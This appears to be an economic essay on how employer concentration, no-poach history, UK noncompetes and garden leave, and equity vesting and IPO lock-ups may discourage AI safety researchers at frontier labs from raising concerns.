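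The practice began in 1986, when two film companies, Lucasfilm and Pixar, agreed not to cold-call each other's employees, according to Conversable Economist's *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* (2025), which summarizes work by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Ruth Zheng. The companies also agreed to tell each other before making an offer to someone who had applied, and not to get into a bidding war.

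In February 2005 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, asked Google's co-founder Sergey Brin to stop recruiting Apple employees, and within two weeks the companies had an agreement. *Collusion through Common Leadership* (Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager, 2024) found from court evidence that the network of such agreements eventually grew to 65 companies. Most agreements let a company hire a rival's employee who applied on their own, though some ruled out bidding wars even in those cases.

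Senior executives enforced the agreements themselves. Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, quotes an email in which Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, about a recruiter. Schmidt apologised and said the company would fire the recruiter "within the hour", and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

A whistleblower prompted the Department of Justice to investigate in early 2009. The department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar in September 2010 and settled with them at once. In its announcement, *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements*, the department said the agreements had probably deprived employees of useful information as well as better jobs. Employees learn from recruiters' calls what they could earn elsewhere. Without those calls, they may underestimate their outside options,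 and in the threshold model, whether they speak depends on the option they believe they have.

The economist Matthew Gibson used salaries that employees reported on the website Glassdoor to compare pay at eight of the companies with pay at other technology companies, before and after the investigation ended the agreements. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024), the later version of the study, estimated that the agreements had reduced salaries by 5.6%. The 2021 brief had put the loss at about 5% and found that the gap had closed by 2012. It also found that stock bonuses were about 40% lower during the agreements, though the data on bonuses were much less complete.

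The true effect on salaries may have been larger than Gibson estimated. Microsoft was one of the main companies in Gibson's comparison group, but Posner and Zheng list it among the participants in the wider conspiracy. If the agreements also held down pay at Microsoft, the comparison would understate the loss.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Antitrust and High-Tech* had argued that the effect was probably small, because employees who wanted to move could still apply. It also suggested that companies might be less willing to work together if each feared losing its best people to the other. That is a reasonable motive for some of the agreements, but Gibson's estimate is hard to reconcile with a small effect. The workers were also well educated, earned an average salary of about $93,000 in 2009 dollars, and lived in a region where people were known for changing jobs often.

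The companies paid much less than their workers lost. Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* gives Gibson's estimate of the total loss as at least $3.1 billion, or around $28,000 per worker over five years. The companies paid $435 million to settle the employees' lawsuit, and no executive was prosecuted. Judge Lucy Koh (2015) approved the largest part of the settlement, about $5,770 per employee, in *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*.

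The case weakens a common argument against monopsony power in AI, that labs competing so hard for staff cannot also hold power over them. The companies made the agreements because they were competing fiercely, which made a truce more valuable to them. They did not have to be few in number, but it helped if they knew each other. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues found that a pair of companies was 12 percentage points more likely to collude after they began to share a director or senior executive, compared with a base rate of 1.2%.

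None of this is evidence that frontier labs have no-poach agreements today, and the legal risk of making them has grown. In 2016 the Justice Department announced that it would treat no-poach agreements as potential crimes. In April 2025 it won its first guilty verdict in a criminal case about competition for workers, according to the law firm WSGR (2025), although that case concerned the wages of home health workers.

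### From pay to tolerance of dissent

Caldwell and colleagues point out that an employer following the markdown formula would apply it to the whole value of a job, conditions as well as pay. If tolerance of dissent is one of those conditions, a lab could offer less of it to avoid delays and bad publicity.

An employer with monopsony power won't necessarily worsen every working condition. Suppose that tolerating objections costs a lab $30,000 a year per researcher, and that researchers value this tolerance at $50,000. Both sides would be better off if the lab tolerated objections and paid each researcher $40,000 less than if it didn't tolerate them. Concentration would therefore make the lab less tolerant only if, for some reason, the lab didn't use its power to lower pay instead.

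One possible reason an employer provides too little of what some workers value is that it sets the same conditions for everyone. Employers have the most reason to please the people they are about to lose or fail to hire. If those people are engineers who would give up only $10,000 for the freedom to object, the lab may not offer it, however much its safety researchers want it. If there were many employers, one would probably cater to the safety researchers, but if there were only three, perhaps none would. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study of Brazilian textile firms that provided too little of the conditions women valued, which fits this explanation. However, they also report that higher-paying companies usually offer conditions at least as good as those at lower-paying ones.

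Another possible reason is discipline. In a model that Caldwell and colleagues adapt, an employer pays more than workers could get elsewhere so that they fear being fired for slacking. If slacking is worth $20,000 to a worker and carries a 20% chance of dismissal, the job has to be worth at least $100,000 more than the outside option to deter it. The threshold model is the same, with objecting in place of slacking. If concentration then lowers the outside option by $50,000, the lab can deter the same objections while paying $50,000 less, or keep pay the same and deter objections worth up to $30,000 to the researcher. High pay may therefore help keep researchers quiet.

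The studies of concentration and collusion described here measured pay, contracts, job ratings and movement between jobs, but none measured whether concentration keeps workers from raising safety concerns. The argument that it does is theoretical and combines two findings from different groups of workers: concentration worsens outside options, and people with worse outside options are more reluctant to complain.

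Economists could use the same national hiring waves to test directly whether workers file fewer safety complaints when their local market becomes more concentrated, and whether regulators uphold a larger share of the complaints they do file. Such a study would need thousands of local markets, so it would have to rely on workers such as nurses and warehouse workers. There are too few frontier labs to run it on AI researchers.

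## How many employers a frontier safety researcher can choose between

The number of employers depends on which jobs the researcher would accept. Suppose only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count, and each has a third of the jobs. The concentration index is then 3,333, compared with 1,845 for an American worker at the 95th percentile. If all eight developers that Bommasani and colleagues listed count, and have equal shares of the jobs, the index falls to 1,250. But three of the eight are Chinese, and a researcher in London or San Francisco may not consider Tencent a realistic next employer. If only the three companies count, a researcher who loses a job at one has just two others to apply to.

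Where people go when they leave is a better guide. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If no other employer took more than 14%, the index for their destinations is about 1,260 to 1,800, equivalent to 5.6 to 7.9 employers taking equal shares. That is concentrated by American standards, but the comparison is loose because this index counts moves and the American one counts vacancies.

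Concentration has probably fallen a good deal in Europe. DeepMind made 49% of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. This reduced DeepMind's own contribution to the concentration index from about 2,400 to about 350. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI gained the most share.

These figures combine safety researchers with the people who build the models. The market for safety researchers alone is probably more concentrated, since a small developer can hire many engineers without hiring anyone to work on safety.

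### How AI researchers came to work for companies

Better long-run data exist for AI researchers in general. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 of them in the United States by matching names on academic papers to employment records held by the Census Bureau. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a college or university, so a researcher at a nonprofit evaluator counts.

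The pay gap between industry and universities widened much more at the top. Adjusted for inflation, 99th-percentile pay for AI researchers rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million a year. The true gap was probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised stock options.

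Young AI academics who left universities increasingly went to large, established companies. In 2017, about 2.6% of AI academics under 40 moved to a company with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history, and another 2.6% moved to other employers outside universities. By 2021, the share moving to large, established companies had risen to 3.8%, while the share moving to other employers was unchanged. Akcigit and colleagues connect this to the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which is the design behind today's language models. It works best with huge amounts of data and computing power, which large companies already had.

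Some of the increase may result from classifying companies by age. Google turned 20 in 2018, so it would count as a younger company for a researcher who joined in 2016 but as an established one for a researcher who joined in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic would still count as younger companies today.

Three years after moving to industry, researchers earned 63% more than similar researchers who had moved between universities. Their output of papers had fallen by about 64%, while their patents had risen more than sixfold. Anyone can read a researcher's papers, but a company usually owns its employees' patents, so researchers who stop publishing may find it harder to prove their ability to another employer. About 70% of those who left for industry stayed there over the next five years.

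The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the current boom in hiring and pay. They include anyone who publishes mainly on AI, whether or not they work on frontier models or safety. They are good evidence that AI research shifted towards companies, but they don't show how many of those companies would compete for a safety researcher now.

### Jobs outside the frontier labs

Researchers can still work on AI safety outside the frontier labs, usually for less money and with less access to the strongest models.

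| Position | Annual pay | Usual access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Superstar at a frontier lab | Over $30 million | The lab's own models, including unreleased ones |
| Typical researcher at a frontier lab | About $1 million | The lab's own models, including unreleased ones |
| Technical post at METR | $286,000–$503,000 | Whatever the labs agree to provide |
| University researcher at the 99th percentile (2021) | $392,000 in 2015 dollars | Mostly public models |
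| Postdoctoral researcher | About $50,000 | Mostly public models |

The lab and postdoc figures are rough estimates from *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The METR range comes from METR's job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, and the university figure comes from Akcigit and colleagues.

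METR offers work close to what a safety researcher does inside a lab. It pays well by most standards, but a researcher who moved there from a $1 million job would lose between about $1 million and $1.4 million over two years. In the threshold model, the researcher with a poor outside option would lose $800,000. The work may make up for some of the lost pay, because a researcher who cares about the mission gives up less of it at METR than at an ordinary software company.

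There are also very few such jobs. METR names 25 technical staff on its website. OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to CNBC figures cited in a recruitment company's *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026*. The guide estimates that Anthropic had between 3,000 and 5,000 employees in May. It is not a strong source, and these totals include sales and other staff, but both labs are clearly much larger than METR. METR might take one or two researchers who had fallen out with a lab, but it could hardly take a whole team.

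An evaluator also needs the labs' cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR free access to models. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies, which protects it from financial pressure. But a researcher who joined METR after a public fight with a lab could still have an employer that needs that lab's help.

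The evaluator Apollo Research and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute do similar work and also depend heavily on developers for access. The institute helps fund METR, so these employers are not entirely separate alternatives.

Start-ups can offer far more money. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start another company, Discovery Loop. Founders like these want to build AI systems, and may have to be persuaded that they need a safety researcher. A start-up can become a frontier lab, as Anthropic did after former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, but training a competitive model cost far less then.

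A start-up's employees may also end up back at a large lab. In May 2026 DeepMind agreed to pay about $100 million to license the start-up Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). Anyone who had joined Contextual to avoid the large labs would have had to decide again where to work.

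University researchers can usually criticise an AI company without risking their main job. But they rarely see unreleased models, and Akcigit and colleagues point out that few universities can afford the computing power that frontier research now requires. A growing share of AI academics' income also comes from second jobs, so some may be reluctant to criticise a company that pays them.

### The case that researchers have the upper hand

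Labs have competed hard to hire and keep people. Meta allegedly offered top OpenAI researchers pay packages of $100 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' equity vest sooner.

Epoch AI explains the top salaries with what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. It requires two conditions:

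1. One person's work can reach a very large market. If a lab's models bring in $20 billion a year and one researcher's idea raises that by half a percent, the idea is worth $100 million a year. (These numbers are invented.)
2. Several good people cannot replace one excellent one. A lab has enough computing power for only a limited number of large experiments. In Epoch AI's example it can run ten at a time, and a superstar learns something useful from three of them while a very good researcher learns from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they tend to learn from the same two.

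Small differences in ability can therefore produce huge differences in pay. Competition between labs adds to the effect, since each may believe that a slight advantage will decide who wins. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that a competitor has not run.

An employee this valuable could have real leverage. Suppose again that delaying a major release by a month would cost a lab $50 million. If losing a star would cost $150 million, and the lab saw a 50% chance that they would leave if it refused to delay, refusing would have an expected cost of $75 million, so the lab would do better to agree.

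Researchers often move between labs. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic, within a day of each other. Thirteen of the 29 people named as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, have now left the company. Fortune (2025) reported data from the investment firm SignalFire showing that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than to go the other way.

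In 2025, according to Zeki, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios partly reflect how fast each company is growing, so they don't directly measure how many people want to leave. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022 and Anthropic's by 152%. If those rates held in 2025, leaving OpenAI was fairly common, since the number who left was roughly 21% of the staff it had at the start of the year. The figure for Anthropic was about 7%.

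Some people may have left DeepMind because of limits on what they could say. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, which made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. Zeki's researchers think the change may have made the lab less attractive. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Still, if enough researchers leave a lab that restricts publication, the restriction hurts the lab, which is close to what the rival claim predicts.

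### Whether that power extends to safety researchers

The evidence most clearly shows that the highest pay goes to a small minority. Epoch AI estimates that superstars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Akcigit and colleagues found the same pattern before the boom. Average earnings for men doing AI research in industry rose by about a third between the 2000s and the 2010s, and for women by slightly less, while pay at the 99th percentile more than tripled between 2001 and 2021. A $100 million offer to one researcher gives no leverage to another whom no other lab has tried to recruit.

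Even so, the colleagues who earn about $1 million a year have some leverage. After a few years, most could afford a long time without work if they have been paid in cash or can sell their shares. But few jobs outside the labs pay nearly as much, so these researchers also have more to lose.

A lab may lose less when a safety researcher leaves than when a model builder does, but this is less certain. Epoch AI's explanation gives some reason to expect it. A safer model also reaches every user, but the lab may earn little from the improvement, and a finding that delays a release costs it money. On the other hand, business customers may refuse to use an unreliable model, and a respected safety team can help a lab recruit. The evidence that labs lose less when safety researchers leave is so far indirect. OpenAI was willing to pay large bonuses to keep some employees, yet it fired three safety researchers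 in October 2026. The reason is disputed, so the dismissals show only that the company was willing to lose those three. A proper test would compare what a lab offers to keep safety researchers and model builders of similar experience, but Zeki's figures on flows and Epoch AI's on pay do not separate the two groups.

Moving to a rival may also achieve nothing if the rival is just as dangerous. Whether it is depends on a judgement about the labs, which data on job moves cannot settle. Jan Leike evidently thought OpenAI and Anthropic differed enough to justify changing employers. The large flow from DeepMind to Anthropic could reflect a wider belief that Anthropic is safer, but it could equally reflect a wish to own Anthropic shares. For researchers who see no difference between the labs, a second offer protects their income but does not make the world safer. Accepting it could even do harm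 by their own standards, since their skills may help the rival move faster.

A reputation for speaking out could also make it harder for a researcher to get another job. Hersch and Viscusi's experiment on applicants whom a previous employer had investigated supports this indirectly, though it concerned workplace misconduct and ordinary jobs. Anthropic, however, hired Leike within weeks of his public criticism of OpenAI. But he was unusually senior, and a lab may be more willing to hire a critic of its competitor than someone likely to criticise any employer.

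A damaged reputation harms a researcher much more when there are few employers. Suppose each lab has a 40% chance of rejecting an outspoken applicant, and decides independently. The chance that every lab rejects the applicant is about 1% with five labs and 16% with two. In practice the decisions would probably not be independent, because managers at different labs know each other and may consult the same former colleagues. This makes rejection by every lab more likely in both cases.

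### Noncompetes and garden leave in Britain

In Britain, a contract can keep researchers from joining a competing lab for months, even if that lab wants to hire them. DeepMind is based in London, and British courts will enforce a noncompete if it is a reasonable way to protect a legitimate business interest. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider in 2025 that DeepMind's noncompetes often lasted six months for people working on Gemini and could last a year for senior researchers. Some spent this time on garden leave, during which an employer pays someone in full but bars them from working elsewhere.

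Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in March 2025 that DeepMind employees contacted him every week to ask how to escape these terms. He called them an "abuse of power". Google answered that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively because the work was sensitive. De Freitas had an interest in criticizing the terms, since Microsoft wanted to hire the same people.

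A researcher on a year's garden leave keeps full pay, but a rival may not hold a job open that long, and the researcher's knowledge of frontier models goes out of date. Someone who took the job to make those models safer also spends the year watching other people build them. Garden leave is more restrictive than an ordinary noncompete in one respect, because it rules out jobs at evaluators and government institutes as well as at competitors. A noncompete might allow those jobs, depending on its wording. A person on garden leave also remains an employee, with an employee's duties to the company, which makes criticising it awkward.

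Noncompetes also weaken a researcher's threat to resign in protest. The lab would lose their work, but no competitor would have it for up to a year, so the departure would do less damage. But the lab has to pay a year's salary for no work, which may be one reason to reserve the longest terms for senior people. Noncompetes have not stopped researchers from leaving DeepMind, though Zeki's worldwide figures combine people in London with people in California.

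California, by contrast, bans noncompetes, and in 2023 it extended the ban to agreements signed elsewhere, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Some DeepMind researchers in Britain have considered moving to California for this reason. Two people doing the same job for Google can therefore have quite different outside options, depending on which office they work in.

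In May 2023 a previous British government said it would limit noncompetes to three months, but it took no action, according to DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts*. The current government asked for views again in the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). The options included a complete ban, a ban for people earning below a certain salary and a limit on how long noncompetes last, according to Withers' *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* (2026).

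About 26% of British workers believe they have a noncompete, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026). The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, supported banning noncompetes for workers paid below a salary threshold and limiting how long they can last for everyone above it.

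In September 2026, 22 AI start-up founders and executives signed an open letter against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). They argued that no company wants to give up these restrictions while its competitors keep them. They also warned that if the government acted only on noncompetes, employers could use other means to retain staff. Some technology and finance companies already require as much as 18 months' notice, according to *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses* (Lyon, 2026).

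On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would legislate on noncompete clauses, but he gave no details of how the law would work (McCafferty 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). Within days, finance and consulting lobby groups were urging him to reform noncompetes rather than abolish them (Ingham 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The Budget later that month gave employers little more clarity, experts told Law360 (*Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*).

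If the government follows the CMA's advice, a DeepMind researcher would almost certainly earn too much to be covered by the ban, so only the time limit would apply. A three-month limit would still be much better than a year, unless DeepMind lengthened its notice periods and put departing staff on garden leave throughout them.

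## Unvested and unsold equity

Unlike a noncompete, which limits where a researcher can work next, equity makes it expensive to leave at all. It does so in California as well as in Britain, without anyone at the lab having to make a threat. A researcher who leaves forfeits unvested shares and may be unable to sell vested ones. Until they sell, a public warning about the company could also reduce their own wealth.

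### What leaving costs during a four-year grant

Suppose a lab hires a researcher on a salary of $500,000 and promises 20,000 shares that vest evenly over four years. The shares are worth $100 each at the time, so the grant is worth $2 million. During the first year the price triples to $300 and then stays there. A rival lab offers the same salary and $2 million of its own shares, also over four years. The table assumes the rival's share price doesn't change.

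| | Leaves after 12 months | Leaves after 24 months | Leaves after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of vested shares | $1.5 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| Shares forfeited | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Value of forfeited shares | $4.5 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Rival's shares that would vest in the same period | $1.5 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Net loss from moving | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |

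The rival's offer replaces only a third of what the researcher gives up. If the first lab's share price had stayed at $100, the offer would have replaced all of it. Vesting by itself therefore does little to stop people moving between labs that pay alike, but it deters them much more once their current lab's share price has risen. A colleague who also received $2 million of shares, but joined after the price had tripled, could accept the rival's offer without losing money.

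Tripling is not an extreme assumption. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion just over a year later, according to Fortune (2026). The share price rose less because the company issued new shares during that time.

In the threshold model, a researcher who saw a 10% chance of changing a decision by objecting and a 20% chance of being dismissed for it would, after 12 months, expect to lose 20% of $3 million in equity, or $600,000. They would therefore object only if the change were worth more than $6 million to them. After 36 months, that threshold would fall to $2 million.

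These figures are for a researcher who can move to another rich lab. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR has no shares to offer, so someone who moved there after 12 months would lose the full $4.5 million, and the threshold would be $9 million. Equity therefore adds to the effect of employer concentration by widening the gap between the few companies that can replace a large grant and the other places a safety researcher might work.

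Vesting also rewards delay. At $300 a share, the researcher in the example earns another $125,000 of equity every month. Someone who has decided to resign in protest therefore has a reason each month to stay one more, and the lab may release the model in the meantime. The lab can also make a new grant before the old one runs out, which keeps the cost of leaving high.

### The wait before the first shares vest

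Many technology companies also have a cliff, a period new employees must wait before any equity vests. Usually, nothing vests for 12 months, and then a quarter of the grant vests at once. In the example, a researcher dismissed after 11 months would lose the whole grant, including $1.5 million due to vest a month later. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) explains that start-ups have for decades used cliffs to retain staff.

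In April 2025, OpenAI cut the wait before new employees' equity begins to vest from 12 months to six, and in December it told employees that it would end the wait altogether. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that xAI had made a similar change that summer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. OpenAI probably had bold research in mind rather than objections to a launch, but the change helps with both. A researcher dismissed after five months would now keep about 2,083 of the 20,000 shares, worth about $208,000 at the original price, instead of none.

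This is good evidence for the rival claim that competition gives researchers power. OpenAI gave up a way of retaining staff because it feared losing candidates to other labs. Walker suggests that OpenAI considered losing candidates a bigger risk than someone leaving after six months with a lot of money. But the change does little for people who have been there longer, because anyone who leaves after a year still forfeits three-quarters of the grant.

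Anthropic still had a six-month wait for shares in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI. Coxon had worked there for four months, so he left with no Anthropic shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) for the Axios article *Scoop*. Giving up the shares probably made his warning more convincing. The loss evidently did not deter him, although his remaining equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, may have made it easier to bear.

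Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked at their companies for years, and Mills presumes that their stock had vested. Some may have waited for it to vest before resigning. But people who grow worried gradually also tend to leave after several years, so their long tenure doesn't show that vesting kept them quiet.

### Vested shares that staff cannot sell

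Employees own their vested shares but may be unable to turn them into cash. A private company's shares do not trade on an open market, and the company usually decides when staff may sell, how many shares, and to whom. A researcher with $3 million of vested shares and $50,000 in the bank could run out of money within months of being fired.

Stock options can make this worse. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and many start-ups give people who leave only about three months to use it. Someone with options on 10,000 shares at $50 each would need $500,000 to buy them, and might owe tax on the gain before they could sell any.

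Selling shares before a company goes public can ease the problem. Some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings privately to investors before the company went public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a June 2026 news report. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic went public, though Walker describes OpenAI's equity as much easier to sell than an ordinary start-up's.

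Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Employees could not sell all their shares at once because they were subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a company goes public.

- **On the first trading day**, a group made up of non-founder directors and officers, current and former employees, and consultants could sell up to 10% of its locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). In the final prospectus, this came to 315 million shares.

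- **After Anthropic reports its 2026 results**, non-founder employees can sell another 35%, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*.

- **Over the following year**, the remaining shares come out of lock-up in batches, with a new one roughly every two weeks after each earnings report, as MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains. Four releases between 15 December and 2 February cover another 1.3 billion shares, but these seem to be mainly for other holders.

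Anthropic's outstanding employee options and stock units covered about 2.8 billion shares. At $83 each, these were worth $232.5 billion, or about $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That average overstates what a typical employee owns, because it includes unvested awards, does not subtract what employees must pay to use their options, and is raised by early hires, who hold far more than recent ones. Even a tenth of it, $4.4 million, is more than four years' pay for a typical researcher at a frontier lab.

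xAI's staff have a similar arrangement. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and its lock-up ends in stages by mid-2027, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

A lock-up affects dissent differently from vesting. Anthropic's lock-up also covers former employees, and researchers who resign keep their locked shares. The lock-up therefore gives them no reason to stay, but it does give them a reason to hope the share price holds up until they can sell.

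### What a public warning could do to the price

Suppose the researcher in the example has 10,000 vested shares worth $3 million and cannot sell them yet. A public warning would cost the researcher $30,000 if it lowered the share price by 1%, and $300,000 if it lowered the price by 10%. Both losses are much smaller than the $2 million the researcher would lose by moving to the rival after 24 months. Unless a warning makes the share price collapse, forfeiting unvested shares is the larger deterrent.

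Options are riskier. If a recent hire can buy shares at $250 and the price is $300, using each option today would bring in $50. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce that to $20, a loss of 60%.

Coxon's resignation suggests that a general warning may have little effect on investors. His post had more than 115 million views by the day Mills interviewed him. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers preparing the Anthropic and OpenAI flotations would describe such a risk to investors. Two months later, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share and then sold at $83. Nobody knows what the price would have been if Coxon had stayed silent, but his warning did not stop the shares from selling above the proposed range.

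One reason may be that Anthropic had told investors much the same thing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A specific revelation, such as a failed test that would delay a major release, might affect the share price much more, but researchers have usually promised to keep that kind of information secret.

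Ordinary market movements can easily exceed the effect of one person's warning. Anthropic's shares fell 21% in their first two days of trading, from an opening price of $111.50 to a close of $88.30. MarketWatch suggested that the large number of shares coming onto the market might explain the weakness.

US law prohibits employees from trading on important information that their company has not made public, so a researcher who has found a serious problem cannot safely sell shares before warning people about it. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by arranging sales on a fixed schedule before they know of any problem. Anthropic considered making rank-and-file employees sell through such plans, according to The Standard. A researcher with such a plan would have fewer shares at stake over time, and could not be tempted to delay a warning until after a sale they had timed themselves.

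A researcher's warning could also lower the value of their colleagues' shares. Based on the prospectus figures, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost its staff about $2.3 billion in total, or $440,000 each on average. A researcher willing to accept their own loss may still hesitate to impose one on everyone they work with. Friends at work might also discourage a warning, even without pressure from management.

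### Stock options and whistleblowing at 663 firms

The most relevant study of equity and silence is about financial misreporting, not safety. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether companies grant ordinary employees more stock options while misleading investors. Employees with options have a financial reason to say nothing, because exposure of the fraud would probably lower the share price.

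They studied 663 firms that faced litigation over their financial reporting between 1996 and 2011. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, gives their main results:

- While they were allegedly misreporting, the firms granted 14% more options than companies that nobody had accused.
- Their grants fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped.
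- Firms that no insider reported had granted 78% more options than firms exposed by a whistleblower.

Call and colleagues concluded that firms discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial incentive to keep quiet. Their evidence is suggestive, but options were not assigned at random. A young company that is growing fast and short of cash might pay its staff in options and also be tempted to exaggerate its profits. When the fraud ends, the company may cut its grants because it is in trouble. Whistleblowers reported only about 10% of the firms, so the 78% difference depends on roughly 66 companies.

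In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published reply, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. He found the results intriguing but wanted further research to rule out other explanations and to learn more about employees' motives. The objection is fair, because the study makes claims about what managers intend and how employees respond, and figures on option grants do not measure either directly.

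The study could also understate the effect, because it includes only firms that were caught. If options kept employees quiet enough at some companies that nobody discovered the fraud, those companies would not be in the data.

For AI labs, the claim about employees matters more than the claim about managers. Labs grant equity mainly to attract and keep staff, so a large grant doesn't suggest that a lab has something to hide. It could still make employees reluctant to speak, though probably less so than in a fraud, where the truth directly undermines the share price. Investors may ignore a safety warning, or even see it as evidence that the company's technology is powerful.

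### How wealth can free employees

Researchers who stay longer own more vested shares and give up less by leaving. In the example, a researcher who moves to the rival after 12 months has $1.5 million in vested shares and gives up $3 million. After 36 months, the researcher has $4.5 million and gives up $1 million. If the vested shares are easy to sell, a researcher who has stayed 36 months can afford to be fired. Frequent share sales and large IPOs should therefore make long-serving staff more willing to raise concerns.

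Rival labs can also help. To match the example researcher's unvested shares, a rival would have to offer $6 million over four years instead of $2 million, a modest sum for companies that compete for superstars. But the new shares would normally have to vest too, so the researcher would be exchanging one unvested grant for another. Cash, or shares that vest immediately, would leave them freer. A rival will also pay this much only for somebody it badly wants, and it has no reason to pay a researcher who would rather join an evaluator or a university.

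Some people care less about money. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people motivated by the work. Many of its early employees came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Equity may still matter to them. The tenth million is worth much less than the first to someone who spends it on themselves, but it may be worth nearly as much to someone who plans to give it away, because it could do nearly as much good. Someone who plans to donate might therefore stay silent to protect the donation, even after they have enough to live on for life.

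Wealth can also encourage people to leave without objecting. On the day of the IPO, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the new money would prompt staff to leave. A researcher who can afford to retire has less reason to spend months arguing with managers. If the most worried people leave first, the lab loses its internal critics, much as Hirschman feared, although former employees with money can afford to criticise it from outside.

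Anthropic employees other than the founders also receive a special class of stock that can vote on certain limited matters but has no economic value, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders' special share has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally appoints a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, employees' votes are useful mainly when the founders agree with them, so they offer little protection to a researcher in dispute with the founders.

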